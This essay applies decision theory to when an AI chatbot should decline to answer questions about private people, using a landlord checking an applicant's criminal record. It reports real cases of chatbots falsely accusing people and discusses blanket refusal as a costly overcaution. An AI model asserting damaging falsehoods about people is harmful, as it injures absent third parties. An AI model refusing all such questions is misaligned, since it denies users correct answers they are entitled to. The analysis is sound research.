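# When an AI system should decline to answer if someone other than the user would bear the cost of an error

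## The decision to answer or abstain, and who pays for each mistake

Developers can let an AI system decline to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading off errors against rejections, or cases left undecided. The rule depends on the costs of an error and a rejection, but not on who bears them. With a chatbot, the two costs often fall on different people, because the user bears the cost of a rejection while an error may harm someone outside the conversation.

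Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether a named applicant for a flat has a criminal conviction. The applicant is a private individual mentioned on very few web pages. Convictions are public record where the applicant lives, and the landlord has an honest reason for asking. If we set hedged replies aside for now, the exchange can end in four ways.

| Outcome | The landlord (user) | The applicant | Anyone else |
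|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Gets what they asked for | Benefits if the record is clean; may lose the flat if it is not, but through no error | Little effect |
| False accusation | Turns away a suitable tenant, usually without knowing it | Loses the flat, and their good name with anyone the landlord tells | Family may share the loss |
| False clearance | Takes on a risk they meant to avoid | Loses nothing, and may gain | Neighbours may share the risk |
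| Abstention | Has to search court records or decide without them | Little effect, unless the landlord reads the silence as a hint | Little effect |

An accuracy score weights both kinds of wrong answer equally, but different people bear most of the loss. If a chatbot wrongly clears an applicant, most of the loss stays with the landlord who chose to rely on it. If it wrongly accuses an applicant, the landlord loses a decent tenant, while the applicant loses a home and possibly much more. The applicant is a third party, which here means a person or body affected by an answer who neither asked for it nor took part in the exchange.

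Chatbots and search engines have already made errors of this kind. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes a reply saying that two young sons had died in a pond near the family home. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the chatbot also said that Holmen had killed them and received a 21-year sentence. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is a public figure, so his case fits the example less exactly, but the harm to him went beyond fear. The Canadian Press reported in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) that a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after reading a Google summary that listed convictions for sexual offences. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’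 concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* found that the details belonged to another man, from Newfoundland. The First Nation lost its headline act, but MacIsaac told The Globe and Mail, in *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), that he feared for his safety.

### Confidence, threshold, coverage and risk

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, but includes a spectrum of responses from "I don't know" to a cautious reply with a disclaimer. For setting a threshold, it works better to say that a system abstains only when it gives no answer to the question asked. Under this narrower definition, "I have no reliable information about this person" is an abstention, while "I can't be sure, but I think he served time for fraud" is an answer, though Wen and colleagues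 would call it partial abstention. A landlord who gets the second reply has still been told about a possible fraud conviction, and may give the hedge little weight.

A system's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The threshold, written t, is the confidence above which it answers and below which it abstains. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to release it. Two numbers then describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answers:

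selective risk = wrong answers given ÷ all answers given

The second figure excludes abstentions. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure, an error that passes the filter and looks to the reader like any other answer.

The invented figures below show how coverage and selective risk change with the threshold. Ten landlords ask about ten applicants, and the rows run from the system's most confident answer to its least. The last two columns give both measures when the threshold is just below that row, so the system answers that question and every one above it.

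| Question | Confidence | Result if the system answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | Correct | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 92% | Correct | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 88% | False accusation | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 85% | Correct | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 77% | Correct | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | False clearance | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 62% | Correct | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 55% | False clearance | 90% | 33% |
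| 10 | 51% | False accusation | 100% | 40% |

With a threshold of 90%, the system answers three landlords, all correctly, and declines to answer the other seven. At 75% it answers six and gets one wrong. At 50% it answers all ten and gets four wrong. *Post-Abstention* (2023) says that as the threshold falls, coverage rises and risk usually rises with it. The table includes an exception, where selective risk drops from 25% to 17% as the system also answers questions 5 and 6. Plotting the last column against the one before it gives a risk-coverage curve.

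Selective risk counts the errors at questions 4 and 7 as one wrong answer each, even though an applicant loses a home because of the first and a landlord has some trouble because of the second. Anyone who picks a threshold from a curve like this implicitly treats the two errors as equally important.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a calibrated system gives at 90% confidence, 90% are right. The system in the table looks overconfident, with an average confidence of 77% and six correct answers out of ten, though ten questions are far too few to be sure. Calibration is distinct from selective risk, and *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines the two separately. If every confidence figure in the table were halved, the questions would stay in the same order and the risk-coverage curve would not change, but a threshold of 75% would make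 the system abstain on every question. A developer who picks a threshold from a measured curve can therefore tolerate poor calibration, but one who calculates it from how bad each outcome would be needs well-calibrated confidence figures.

Common test scores also assign a value to abstaining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it midway between the two. In the example of the ten landlords, accuracy is highest, at 60%, when the system answers all ten. Hallucination rate is lowest, at zero, when it answers no more than three. The difference between them peaks at 40 points, with either six or eight answers. The three scores therefore reward different levels of caution, and none of them accounts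 for who is harmed by an error.

### What changes when the injured person is absent

Ordinary caution protects the person who asked. If the landlord had asked whether a second-hand boiler was reliable, a wrong answer would have cost the landlord money, but the landlord could have sought a second opinion or chosen to accept the risk. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists such consent among the factors that affect how much weight to give a potential harm, with the example of a user who wants information that could harm only themselves. The applicant, by contrast, has not accepted the risk and has no chance to check the answer.

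In F-Secure's *Consumer AI Survey* (2026), 35.5% of chatbot users in Britain and the United States said they rarely or never check replies that sound confident. The exact figure deserves caution because F-Secure sells security products and has some interest in the finding. Still, a landlord who skips the check gives up a protection of their own and also the only one the applicant had.

The applicant may also never learn what the system said about them. MacIsaac found out because the chief wrote to him about his "past criminal convictions", a phrase quoted in Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*. Holmen found out because he happened to ask about himself. He was the user in that exchange, but he would be a third party if someone else asked about him. A rejected tenant more often hears only that the flat has gone. They cannot correct a statement they do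 not know about, and the developer receives no complaint to alert it to the error.

The developer does receive feedback from users. Wen and colleagues describe training methods that adjust a model towards the answers people prefer, and note that these can reduce excessive abstention. They also warn that the methods can have the opposite effect where the preference data favours abstention or the reward overemphasises safety. A landlord who gets a fluent, specific and false account of a conviction cannot tell that it is false and may well rate it as helpful, but is unlikely to rate "I don't know" as highly. The applicant gives no rating, so unless the developer accounts for the applicant's loss in some other way, this feedback will tend to favour answering.

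The imbalance grows when many users ask about the same person. Anthropic asks its models to treat a reply as a policy and to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. In the landlord's case, those users would include employers, neighbours and new acquaintances, all asking about the same applicant. If the model makes the same mistake each time, the applicant suffers from all 1,000 errors, while each user suffers from only one.

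Developers' written rules only partly address errors that harm someone other than the user. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives damaging and inaccurate information about a person as an example of an error its models might make. However, its advice on when to express uncertainty refers to the consequences "to the user" of relying on a wrong answer, before calling more broadly for caution wherever inaccuracies could do real-world damage. It also ranks the possible outcomes, from a confident right answer at the top, through "no answer" in the middle, to a confident wrong answer at the bottom. This ranking can't provide a threshold for abstaining, because that depends on how much worse a confident wrong answer is than no answer, and the difference is unlikely to be the same for a false accusation as for a false clearance. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025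 and again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), so the wording quoted here is specific to the October 2025 version.

### Private facts and malicious requests

Chatbots also decline questions about people for two other reasons, and a confidence threshold addresses neither. Some answers would disclose facts that are true but private. The October 2025 *Model Spec* tells models not to give out private or sensitive information about people even where it is available online. Other requests are made in order to hurt someone, as when a stalker asks where a former partner now lives. In both cases the answer would still be objectionable if it were certain to be correct, and certainty about the home address would make matters worse. In the landlord's case, on the assumptions made above, the harm comes entirely from the chance of error, so it shrinks as the system becomes more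 reliable.

In a similar framework from Wen and colleagues, a designer scores each exchange on whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is, and whether the question and answer fit human values, which include privacy and safety. The system abstains outright if any score is zero.

A refusal to discuss a private person can come from low confidence or from a habit of declining to discuss private individuals at all, and the two look the same from outside. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, includes a test called "Private Person Defamation", in which a user looks for information about a real person and may get details that are partly false and prejudicial. The models refused in the great majority of attempts, though the results varied a good deal by language and by name. When asked about a lawsuit that did not exist, they almost always rejected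 the premise, except in the one low-resource language tested. These results are encouraging for the people concerned, but they don't show which kind of refusal occurred. Giving the system good court records would help show this, because a system that had refused out of low confidence should then answer, while one that had refused out of habit would still decline.

A developer could have the system decline every question about a private person's record, in effect setting the threshold at 100%. This would prevent false accusations against applicants, but landlords would lose every correct answer, and applicants with clean records would lose the correct "no" that might have helped them. Anthropic tells its models never to regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

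### Three questions about the threshold

If neither answering everything nor refusing everything is right, the system needs a threshold for when to answer. The user-only threshold counts only the landlord's gains and losses, while the all-parties threshold also counts the applicant's losses. A short formula relates each threshold to the gains and losses from each outcome. The hard part is estimating the applicant's loss and deciding how much weight to give it.

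A rule such as "answer above 95%" protects the applicant only if the system can apply it. The system's confidence estimates must be reliable even for a person who appears on three web pages, and it must abstain when its confidence is below 95%.

Who should decide when the system abstains? Landlords would rather have answers, and the developer wants landlords to keep using the product. Legislators and courts can represent the applicant's interests, but courts generally do so only after the damage, in suits like the one described in the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), and only for people who have found out what the system generated about them.

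## Deriving the threshold from the costs

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from work on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treats reading a worn or badly printed character as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer gives each possible outcome a weight in advance, and the best machine is the one with the lowest expected loss.

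In the simplest version, a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs d, which is between 0 and 1. Under Chow's rule, as described in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021), the system gives the most likely answer if the probability that it is correct exceeds 1 − d, and otherwise abstains. If an abstention costs a fifth as much as an error, the system has to be more than 80% sure to answer.

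Let p be the probability that the most likely answer is correct. Giving that answer has an average cost of 1 − p, and any other answer costs at least as much because it is no more likely to be correct. Abstaining costs d. Answering therefore has the lower average cost when 1 − p is less than d, that is, when p exceeds 1 − d. The choice on one question doesn't affect the cost of any other, so choosing the lower-cost option on each question also minimizes the total cost. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) derives the rule by the same case-by-case comparison.

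Applying the rule only requires determining which side of the threshold a probability falls on. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with d at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

### Splitting the cost between the user and the third party

Chow's rule has a single number for the cost of an error, which in the landlord's case has to cover losses to two people. To separate them, let b be the landlord's gain from a correct answer, u the landlord's loss from a wrong one, and r the landlord's loss from an abstention. Let h be the applicant's loss from a wrong answer and w the weight on that loss, so that a w of 1 counts it in full and a w of 0 ignores it. Then:

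value of answering = pb − (1 − p)(u + wh)

value of abstaining = −r

Answering is worth more when p(b + u + wh) exceeds u + wh − r, which gives the threshold:

t = (u + wh − r) ÷ (b + u + wh)

This is Chow's rule in different units. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a general form in which correct answers, errors and rejections can each have any cost. It replaces d with the extra cost of a rejection over a correct answer, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct answer. Here that ratio is (b + r) ÷ (b + u + wh), and subtracting it from 1 gives t.

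Suppose the landlord loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a correct one (b = u = 1), and an abstention causes no loss (r = 0). The user-only threshold (w = 0) is then 1 ÷ 2, or 0.50. If the applicant loses 18 times as much as the landlord from a wrong answer, and that loss counts in full, the all-parties threshold is 19 ÷ 20, or 0.95.

The landlord's loss from an abstention lowers both thresholds. If the landlord loses as much from an abstention as from a wrong answer (r = 1), the user-only threshold falls to 0, because a guess can't leave the landlord worse off than an abstention would. The all-parties threshold falls only to 0.90. A developer who studied only landlords could therefore conclude that the system should never abstain, even though it needs 90% confidence to answer once the applicant's losses are included.

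The next table shows how t depends on w and h, with b = u = 1 and r = 0.

| Weight on the applicant's loss | h = 2 | h = 8 | h = 18 | h = 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| w = 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The weight w and the harm h affect the threshold only through their product. Someone who puts the harm to the applicant at 8 and counts it in full gets the same threshold as someone who puts it at 16 and counts half. People who agree about the harm can still want different thresholds if they weight it differently.

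Once wh is large, doubling it roughly halves the chance of error that the system will accept, even though t changes little. For example, when h is 18, halving w lowers t only from 0.95 to 0.91 but raises the acceptable chance of error from 5% to 9%.

If 1,000 users ask about the same applicant, the applicant's possible losses add up, but so do the users' gains from correct answers. The threshold t stays the same if both grow in proportion. It rises if the harm compounds, for instance if the applicant can recover from one refusal but becomes homeless after ten. It falls if later errors add little to the damage from the first.

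### The threshold as a penalty for errors

Any threshold can also be written as a marking scheme. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses k points. If the system's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)k, which is positive when p exceeds k ÷ (1 + k). To set the threshold at t, k must therefore be t ÷ (1 − t). The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.50, 3 points at 0.75, 9 at 0.90 and 19 at 0.95.

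Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating this penalty in the instructions of ordinary AI tests. (Their preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They note that scoring by accuracy alone corresponds to a threshold of zero, so a model scores best by always guessing. Experiments are needed to show whether models told the penalty answer only when their confidence is above the corresponding threshold.

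With b = 1 and r = 0, the penalty is u + wh. The 19 points in the landlord's case are 1 for the landlord and 18 for the applicant. *TIAR* (2026), which studies how to train models to abstain, examines a reward scheme of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and notes that this sets the threshold at 0.5. On the landlord's figures, a developer who trains with that scheme has set w to zero, perhaps unintentionally.

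The penalty also determines the expected loss from deciding on the wrong side of the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) derives this loss as (1 + k) times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. With a penalty of 19, a system that answers at 0.90 confidence does 1 point worse on average than if it had abstained, and at 0.60 it does 7 points worse. Excessive caution loses much less: 0.8 of a point for abstaining at 0.99, and only 1 point for abstaining when certain. When the third party has a lot to lose, setting the threshold somewhat too high is a much smaller mistake than setting it far too low.

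### Separate thresholds for accusing and clearing

The formula so far assigns the same h to every wrong answer, but a false clearance doesn't harm the applicant. A single threshold of 0.95 would make the system withhold a "no" that it was 90% sure of, without protecting the applicant.

The solution is to calculate the expected loss from each answer separately. Let q be the probability that the applicant has a conviction. Suppose the total loss to everyone is 1 for an abstention, 20 for a false accusation, 4 for a false clearance, and 0 for a correct answer.

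- Saying "yes" costs 20(1 − q) on average. This is less than 1, the cost of abstaining, when q is above 0.95.
- Saying "no" costs 4q on average, which is less than 1 when q is below 0.25.

The system should therefore say yes when the probability of yes is above 0.95, say no when it is below 0.25, and abstain in between. This means it needs 95% confidence to accuse and 75% to clear. In the invented table of ten landlords, these thresholds would have stopped all four wrong answers, since the false accusations came at 88% and 51% confidence and the false clearances at 70% and 55%. They would still have allowed any correct clearance at 77% confidence or more.

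Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the same reasoning to robots controlled by language models, which have to choose between carrying out an instruction, asking about it and refusing it. The thresholds come from Yao's model, which sorts cases into accept, defer and reject. Derner's losses include the three numbers above: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for an unnecessary question. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, similarly set two cutoffs on one probability and have a person review the cases in between. One of their examples is credit scoring, which labels customers "good" or "bad".

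The option to abstain matters most when the two errors have very different costs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, gives the rule for a system that must choose one of two answers. The system should pick the riskier answer only if the odds in its favour exceed the ratio of the two error costs. Here the ratio is 20 to 4, so the system would answer yes when q is above 0.83 and no otherwise. If q were 0.80, it would tell the landlord that the applicant had a clean record, despite estimating that a conviction was four times as likely as not. That answer costs 3.2 on average, while abstaining costs 1 and doesn't require the system to give an answer that is probably false by its own estimate.

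### Replies that make several claims

A landlord may ask the system to summarize what it knows about an applicant and get a paragraph with ten factual claims. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95^10). For that chance to reach 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be true.

Claims about a person are often not independent. When Google's summary of Ashley MacIsaac drew on another man's record, one mistaken identity made the details wrong together. If ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, were always either all true or all false, the chance of an error-free paragraph would be 95%. If no two were ever false at once, it would be 50%, which is the worst case. The expected number of false claims is half a claim per paragraph in every case, but a mistaken identity makes them occur together, and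 a consistent false story is probably more believable than a single odd detail.

Kalai and colleagues count a reply with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. The single count is poorly suited to protecting third parties, because a wrong graduation year would count as much as a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. A system would also have to be sure of every detail in a reply, so it would rarely answer.

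It makes more sense to treat each claim separately. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) state Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, so the threshold varies too, but the comparison works as before. On the landlord's figures, a graduation year that harms nobody if it is wrong needs 50% confidence, and a conviction needs 95%. The system can give the graduation year and leave out the conviction. This works only if the omission doesn't itself suggest something. If the system covers a person's schooling and jobs in detail and then declines to discuss criminal records, the landlord may draw the wrong conclusion.

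### When silence harms the applicant, or a true answer helps

The basic formula assumes that third parties lose only when the system gives a wrong answer. Both halves of that assumption can fail. If the landlord treats "I don't know" as a bad sign, an abstention can cost the applicant the flat. If the system correctly reports a clean record, the applicant may gain one. Let a be the applicant's loss from an abstention and g the gain from a correct answer. The threshold becomes:

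t = (u + wh − r − wa) ÷ (b + wg + u + wh)

Both additions lower the threshold. With b = u = w = 1, r = 0 and h = 18, the threshold is 0.95 without them. Setting a = 4 lowers it to 0.75, setting g = 5 lowers it to 0.76, and doing both lowers it to 0.60. So concern for the third party doesn't always mean the system should decline more often.

However, this single threshold can mislead in the same way as before, because it lowers the bar for accusations as well as clearances. Applicants with a clean record are the ones harmed by an unexplained silence and helped by a correct answer. In the two-threshold example, suppose an abstention still costs 1 if the applicant has a conviction but costs 4 if they don't. The threshold for saying yes falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, while the threshold for saying no rises from 0.25 to 0.57. So if silence is incriminating, the system should clear people more readily,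 with almost no change to how readily it accuses them.

That last figure is above one half, so by this arithmetic "no" is the better answer within a narrow range where a conviction is slightly more likely than not. A developer who doesn't want the system to assert things it considers probably false would have it stop saying "no" at 0.50 and accept the small extra cost.

Derner includes a loss of this kind in the robot's loss table. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 instead of 1, because a person who insists may talk the robot into carrying it out. The threshold for acting is then 18 ÷ 19, still about 0.95, while the threshold for refusing rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

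The neighbours whom a false clearance may put at risk are also third parties. Their expected loss adds to the cost of that error, which makes the system less likely to say no. With several third parties, wh becomes a sum with one term for each, and the terms for accusing can involve different people from the terms for clearing.

### When nobody knows the costs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) take a strict view of what to do without a reliable figure for h. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, they gave language models decisions with two possible errors, such as whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the model should intervene when the probability of a dropout is at least 0.091. When they removed one of the costs, there was no threshold, and they counted a response as correct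 only if the model gave its probability, named the missing cost and made no decision.

A chatbot can't wait for someone to fill in the missing figure, since answering and abstaining both have consequences. Its developer can instead set a target that doesn't mention costs, such as Chow's 1957 target of making as few errors as possible at a given rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) notes that costs are hard to state when an error and a rejection have different physical units, much like the difficulty of comparing a landlord's afternoon at the courthouse with an applicant's home. The paper studies two alternatives, in which the developer either caps selective risk and maximises coverage, or fixes a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. It proves that both lead to the same kind of rule as explicit costs do, which is to answer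 when the expected loss is below some cutoff.

So a developer who sets a target still implicitly decides how much errors matter. If the resulting cutoff is 90% confidence, then with b = u = 1 and r = 0 the developer has set wh to 8, whether or not anyone discussed the applicant. A target for average error can also leave one person at high risk. Nine answers at 99% confidence and one at 60% have an expected error rate of 4.9%, which meets a 5% target, but the tenth applicant faces a 40% chance of a false statement.

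Guan and colleagues designed a method for error costs that are unequal and unknown. It separately limits the share of examples in each of two classes that can be rejected, meaning left unclassified, where an earlier method had one limit for both. They compared the two methods on four public datasets. In the abalone dataset, the rarer class made up about 8% of the examples. With an overall limit of 10%, the earlier method, set to treat the two errors as equally costly, rejected 30% of the rarer class and 8% of the other. The new method rejected between 9% and 10% of each. An overall rejection rate can therefore look acceptable even when the rate for a small group is much higher. Limits on rejection don't directly prevent false accusations, though, and someone still has to choose the limits.

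A rough range for h can be more useful than either kind of target. *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (2015) studies how the thresholds for accepting, deferring and rejecting change when losses vary over time or are given as intervals. The landlord's case needs only simple arithmetic. If the applicant's loss h is between 8 and 98, with w = 1, b = u = 1 and r = 0, the threshold is between 0.90 and 0.99. For any loss in that range, the system should answer when its confidence is above 0.99 and abstain when it is below 0.90, so the uncertainty about h matters only when confidence falls between those values.

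When the size of the loss is uncertain, the developer should average the possible losses, not the thresholds. If losses of 8 and 98 are equally likely, the average is 53 and the threshold is 54 ÷ 55, or about 0.98. The midpoint of the two thresholds, about 0.95, is too low because errors in the severe case do much more harm than abstentions in the mild one. A developer who won't assign odds to the two losses and only wants to minimize the worst possible regret also arrives at 0.98.

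### The inputs that theory can't supply

The derivation takes h, w and p as given. For h, Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harms, but call this "impractical" because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They suggest stating thresholds openly even if the figures are somewhat arbitrary. That is reasonable for a test, where the aim is to compare models on equal terms. It is less satisfactory for a deployed chatbot, where an applicant could lose a home because of an arbitrary threshold.

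Derner says the values in the robot's table of losses "state a preference rather than an estimate". That is particularly true of w, because measuring the applicant's loss cannot determine how much it should count against the landlord's convenience. A developer can at least check how much a conclusion depends on the figures. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, did this for software that sends support requests to the right team. The main analysis assumed costs of 0 for a correct route, 1 for human review and 5 for a wrong route, which gives a break-even confidence of 0.80. Gupta then tried 16 combinations of costs. In 14 of them, thresholds chosen on separate data did better than both routing everything and reviewing everything. The case for some abstention was therefore fairly robust, but the right amount depended on the costs.

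A good estimate of h won't make up for a bad estimate of p. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. If a correct answer gains 1 point and an error loses 19, each such answer loses 1 point on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This is a reason, besides their different costs, to set separate thresholds for accusations and clearances.

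Gupta's results include both underconfident and overconfident models. For a simple statistical classifier, the cheapest of five thresholds on the tuning data was 0.60, well below the theoretical 0.80. The classifier was therefore underconfident on tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.80, since letting it route them could save money only if it got more than 80% of them right. The language models were overconfident. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, reported 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 46%. Recalibration lowered its confidence to 48%, but every ticket still had the same score, so no threshold could separate good answers from bad ones. With recalibrated scores and a threshold of 0.80, seven of the eight language-model set-ups sent every ticket to a human, and the eighth routed 19 out of 1,000. The language models had to sort tickets without definitions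 of the categories, so their low accuracy is weak evidence about current models in general.

A crude measure of confidence may also be unable to reach a strict threshold. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Derner tested this with ten samples per instruction. If even unanimous answers are right only 90% of the time, a system that must be 95% sure will never act. In two of the six model set-ups, a robot that relied on agreement alone never carried out a clear instruction. Adding the models' graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved the problem in all the test sets.

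## How much weight the absent person's loss should have, and who should decide

Choosing w, the weight on the applicant's loss, means deciding how far one person may put another at risk. Economists, judges and moral philosophers have long argued about this, and their answers can be converted into thresholds. Economics and negligence law both give, for different reasons, the 0.95 already calculated for the landlord's case (b = u = w = 1, r = 0, h = 18), while some rights-based views give a much higher threshold.

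### Charging for the loss, or bargaining over it

Economists call the applicant's loss an externality, meaning a loss that a decision imposes on someone who has no part in it. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) uses the standard example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Economists who followed Arthur Pigou wanted to make the owner pay for the damage, tax the owner an equivalent amount, or keep factories out of residential districts. For a chatbot, the counterparts would be damages, a fee for each false accusation, and a ban on answering questions about private people's records.

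Charging the developer for false accusations gives it a reason to account for the applicant's loss. Suppose the developer already shares the landlord's gains and losses, because satisfied landlords keep paying. If it also owes 18 for every false accusation, it does best when the chatbot accuses only if the probability of being right is above 0.95, whether or not the developer cares about applicants. However, if only one false accusation in ten is discovered, the developer expects to pay 1.8 per error, and its best threshold drops to 0.74. To restore the 0.95 threshold, the charge for each discovered error would have to be 180. A regulator could avoid relying on complaints by testing the chatbot on people whose records it has already checked, then charging for the estimated number of errors.

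Coase objected that protecting the neighbours also harms the factory owner. Similarly, refusing to answer about the applicant harms the landlord. In the passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), Coase concluded that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm".

Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would settle on the most valuable arrangement whichever of them the law favoured. In one example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. A rancher who is liable pays $3 in damages for keeping it. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, so keeping it means turning down $3. The third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd is the same size.

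The same reasoning applies to the landlord and the applicant. When the system is 90% sure of a conviction, the landlord gains 0.8 on average from an answer and the applicant loses 1.8. An applicant who knew only the error rate would pay more for silence than the landlord would need to give up the answer, so they would agree on silence. Above 95%, the answer is worth more to the landlord than silence is to the applicant, so they would make no deal. Costless bargaining therefore also gives the all-parties threshold, though an applicant who has to buy silence ends up poorer than one who is entitled to it.

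Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The applicant can't start bargaining, because they don't know that anyone has asked about them. If they did know, offering money for silence would make them look guilty. When bargaining costs too much, the initial legal rule affects the outcome, and Coase lists direct government regulation among the alternatives to bargaining.

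### Abstention as a precaution

Courts in negligence cases decide whether someone should have taken more care. The best-known formula comes from an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo, 21 hours after its attendant had gone ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. The court held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, and reduced what the owner could recover for the sinking.

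With a chatbot, the precaution is to abstain, and the burden is the value of the answer that the landlord gives up. At 90% confidence, the burden is 0.8 and the applicant's expected loss is 0.1 × 18, or 1.8, so answering is negligent. At 97%, the burden is 0.94 and the expected loss is 0.54, so the system may answer. The two are equal at 95% confidence. The Hand formula is therefore the all-parties threshold with w set to 1, which gives a stranger's loss the same weight as the burden of preventing it.

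Hand added that the danger varies with place and time, and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. By the same logic, an AI system should be more confident before giving an answer that decides who gets a flat than before giving one that settles an idle argument. Hand also limited the duty, since an attendant "must go ashore at times".

There may be a less burdensome precaution than abstaining. In an exchange published on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a chatbot reported plagiarism allegations against a law professor, then withdrew them when the user asked to hear more. A developer could prompt the system with that follow-up question before it replies to the user. If this check caught two in three errors and discarded no correct answers, it would raise the accuracy of the answers given from 90% to about 96%, enough to pass the landlord's threshold. Under Hand's test, a developer who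 skipped a check with so little burden would look careless even if answering without it were otherwise defensible. A claimant would still have to prove carelessness, which the claimant in *Walters v. OpenAI* failed to do, according to Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026).

### Ten guilty people and one innocent

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2020) shows how lawyers turn this into a standard of proof. If β is the ratio of false convictions to false acquittals, here 1/10, the probability of guilt required to convict is 1 ÷ (β + 1), which is 10/11, or about 0.91.

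They point out that the maxim may compare either how bad the two errors are or how often each should happen. The first reading fits directly into the threshold formula. With b = u = 1 and r = 0, a threshold of 10/11 means that wh is 9, half the figure assumed for the applicant. There are reasons to go above ten to one for a chatbot. The applicant gets no hearing before the accusation, and a landlord who gets no answer can still search court records, whereas an acquittal usually ends the matter. A home being at stake isn't enough by itself to justify a higher ratio. Kaplow (2012) notes in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes make both errors worse, and that multiplying both harms by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

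The second reading, about how often each error happens, doesn't yield a threshold at all. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, argues that a 91% standard can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell guilt from innocence and how many defendants are guilty. Two invented groups of applicants show why, even for a perfectly calibrated system that accuses above 0.91:

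| Confidence that the applicant has a conviction | False accusations | Convictions left unreported |
|---|---|---|
| 99% for 100 applicants, 50% for another 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 92% for 100 applicants, 50% for another 10 | 8 | 5 |

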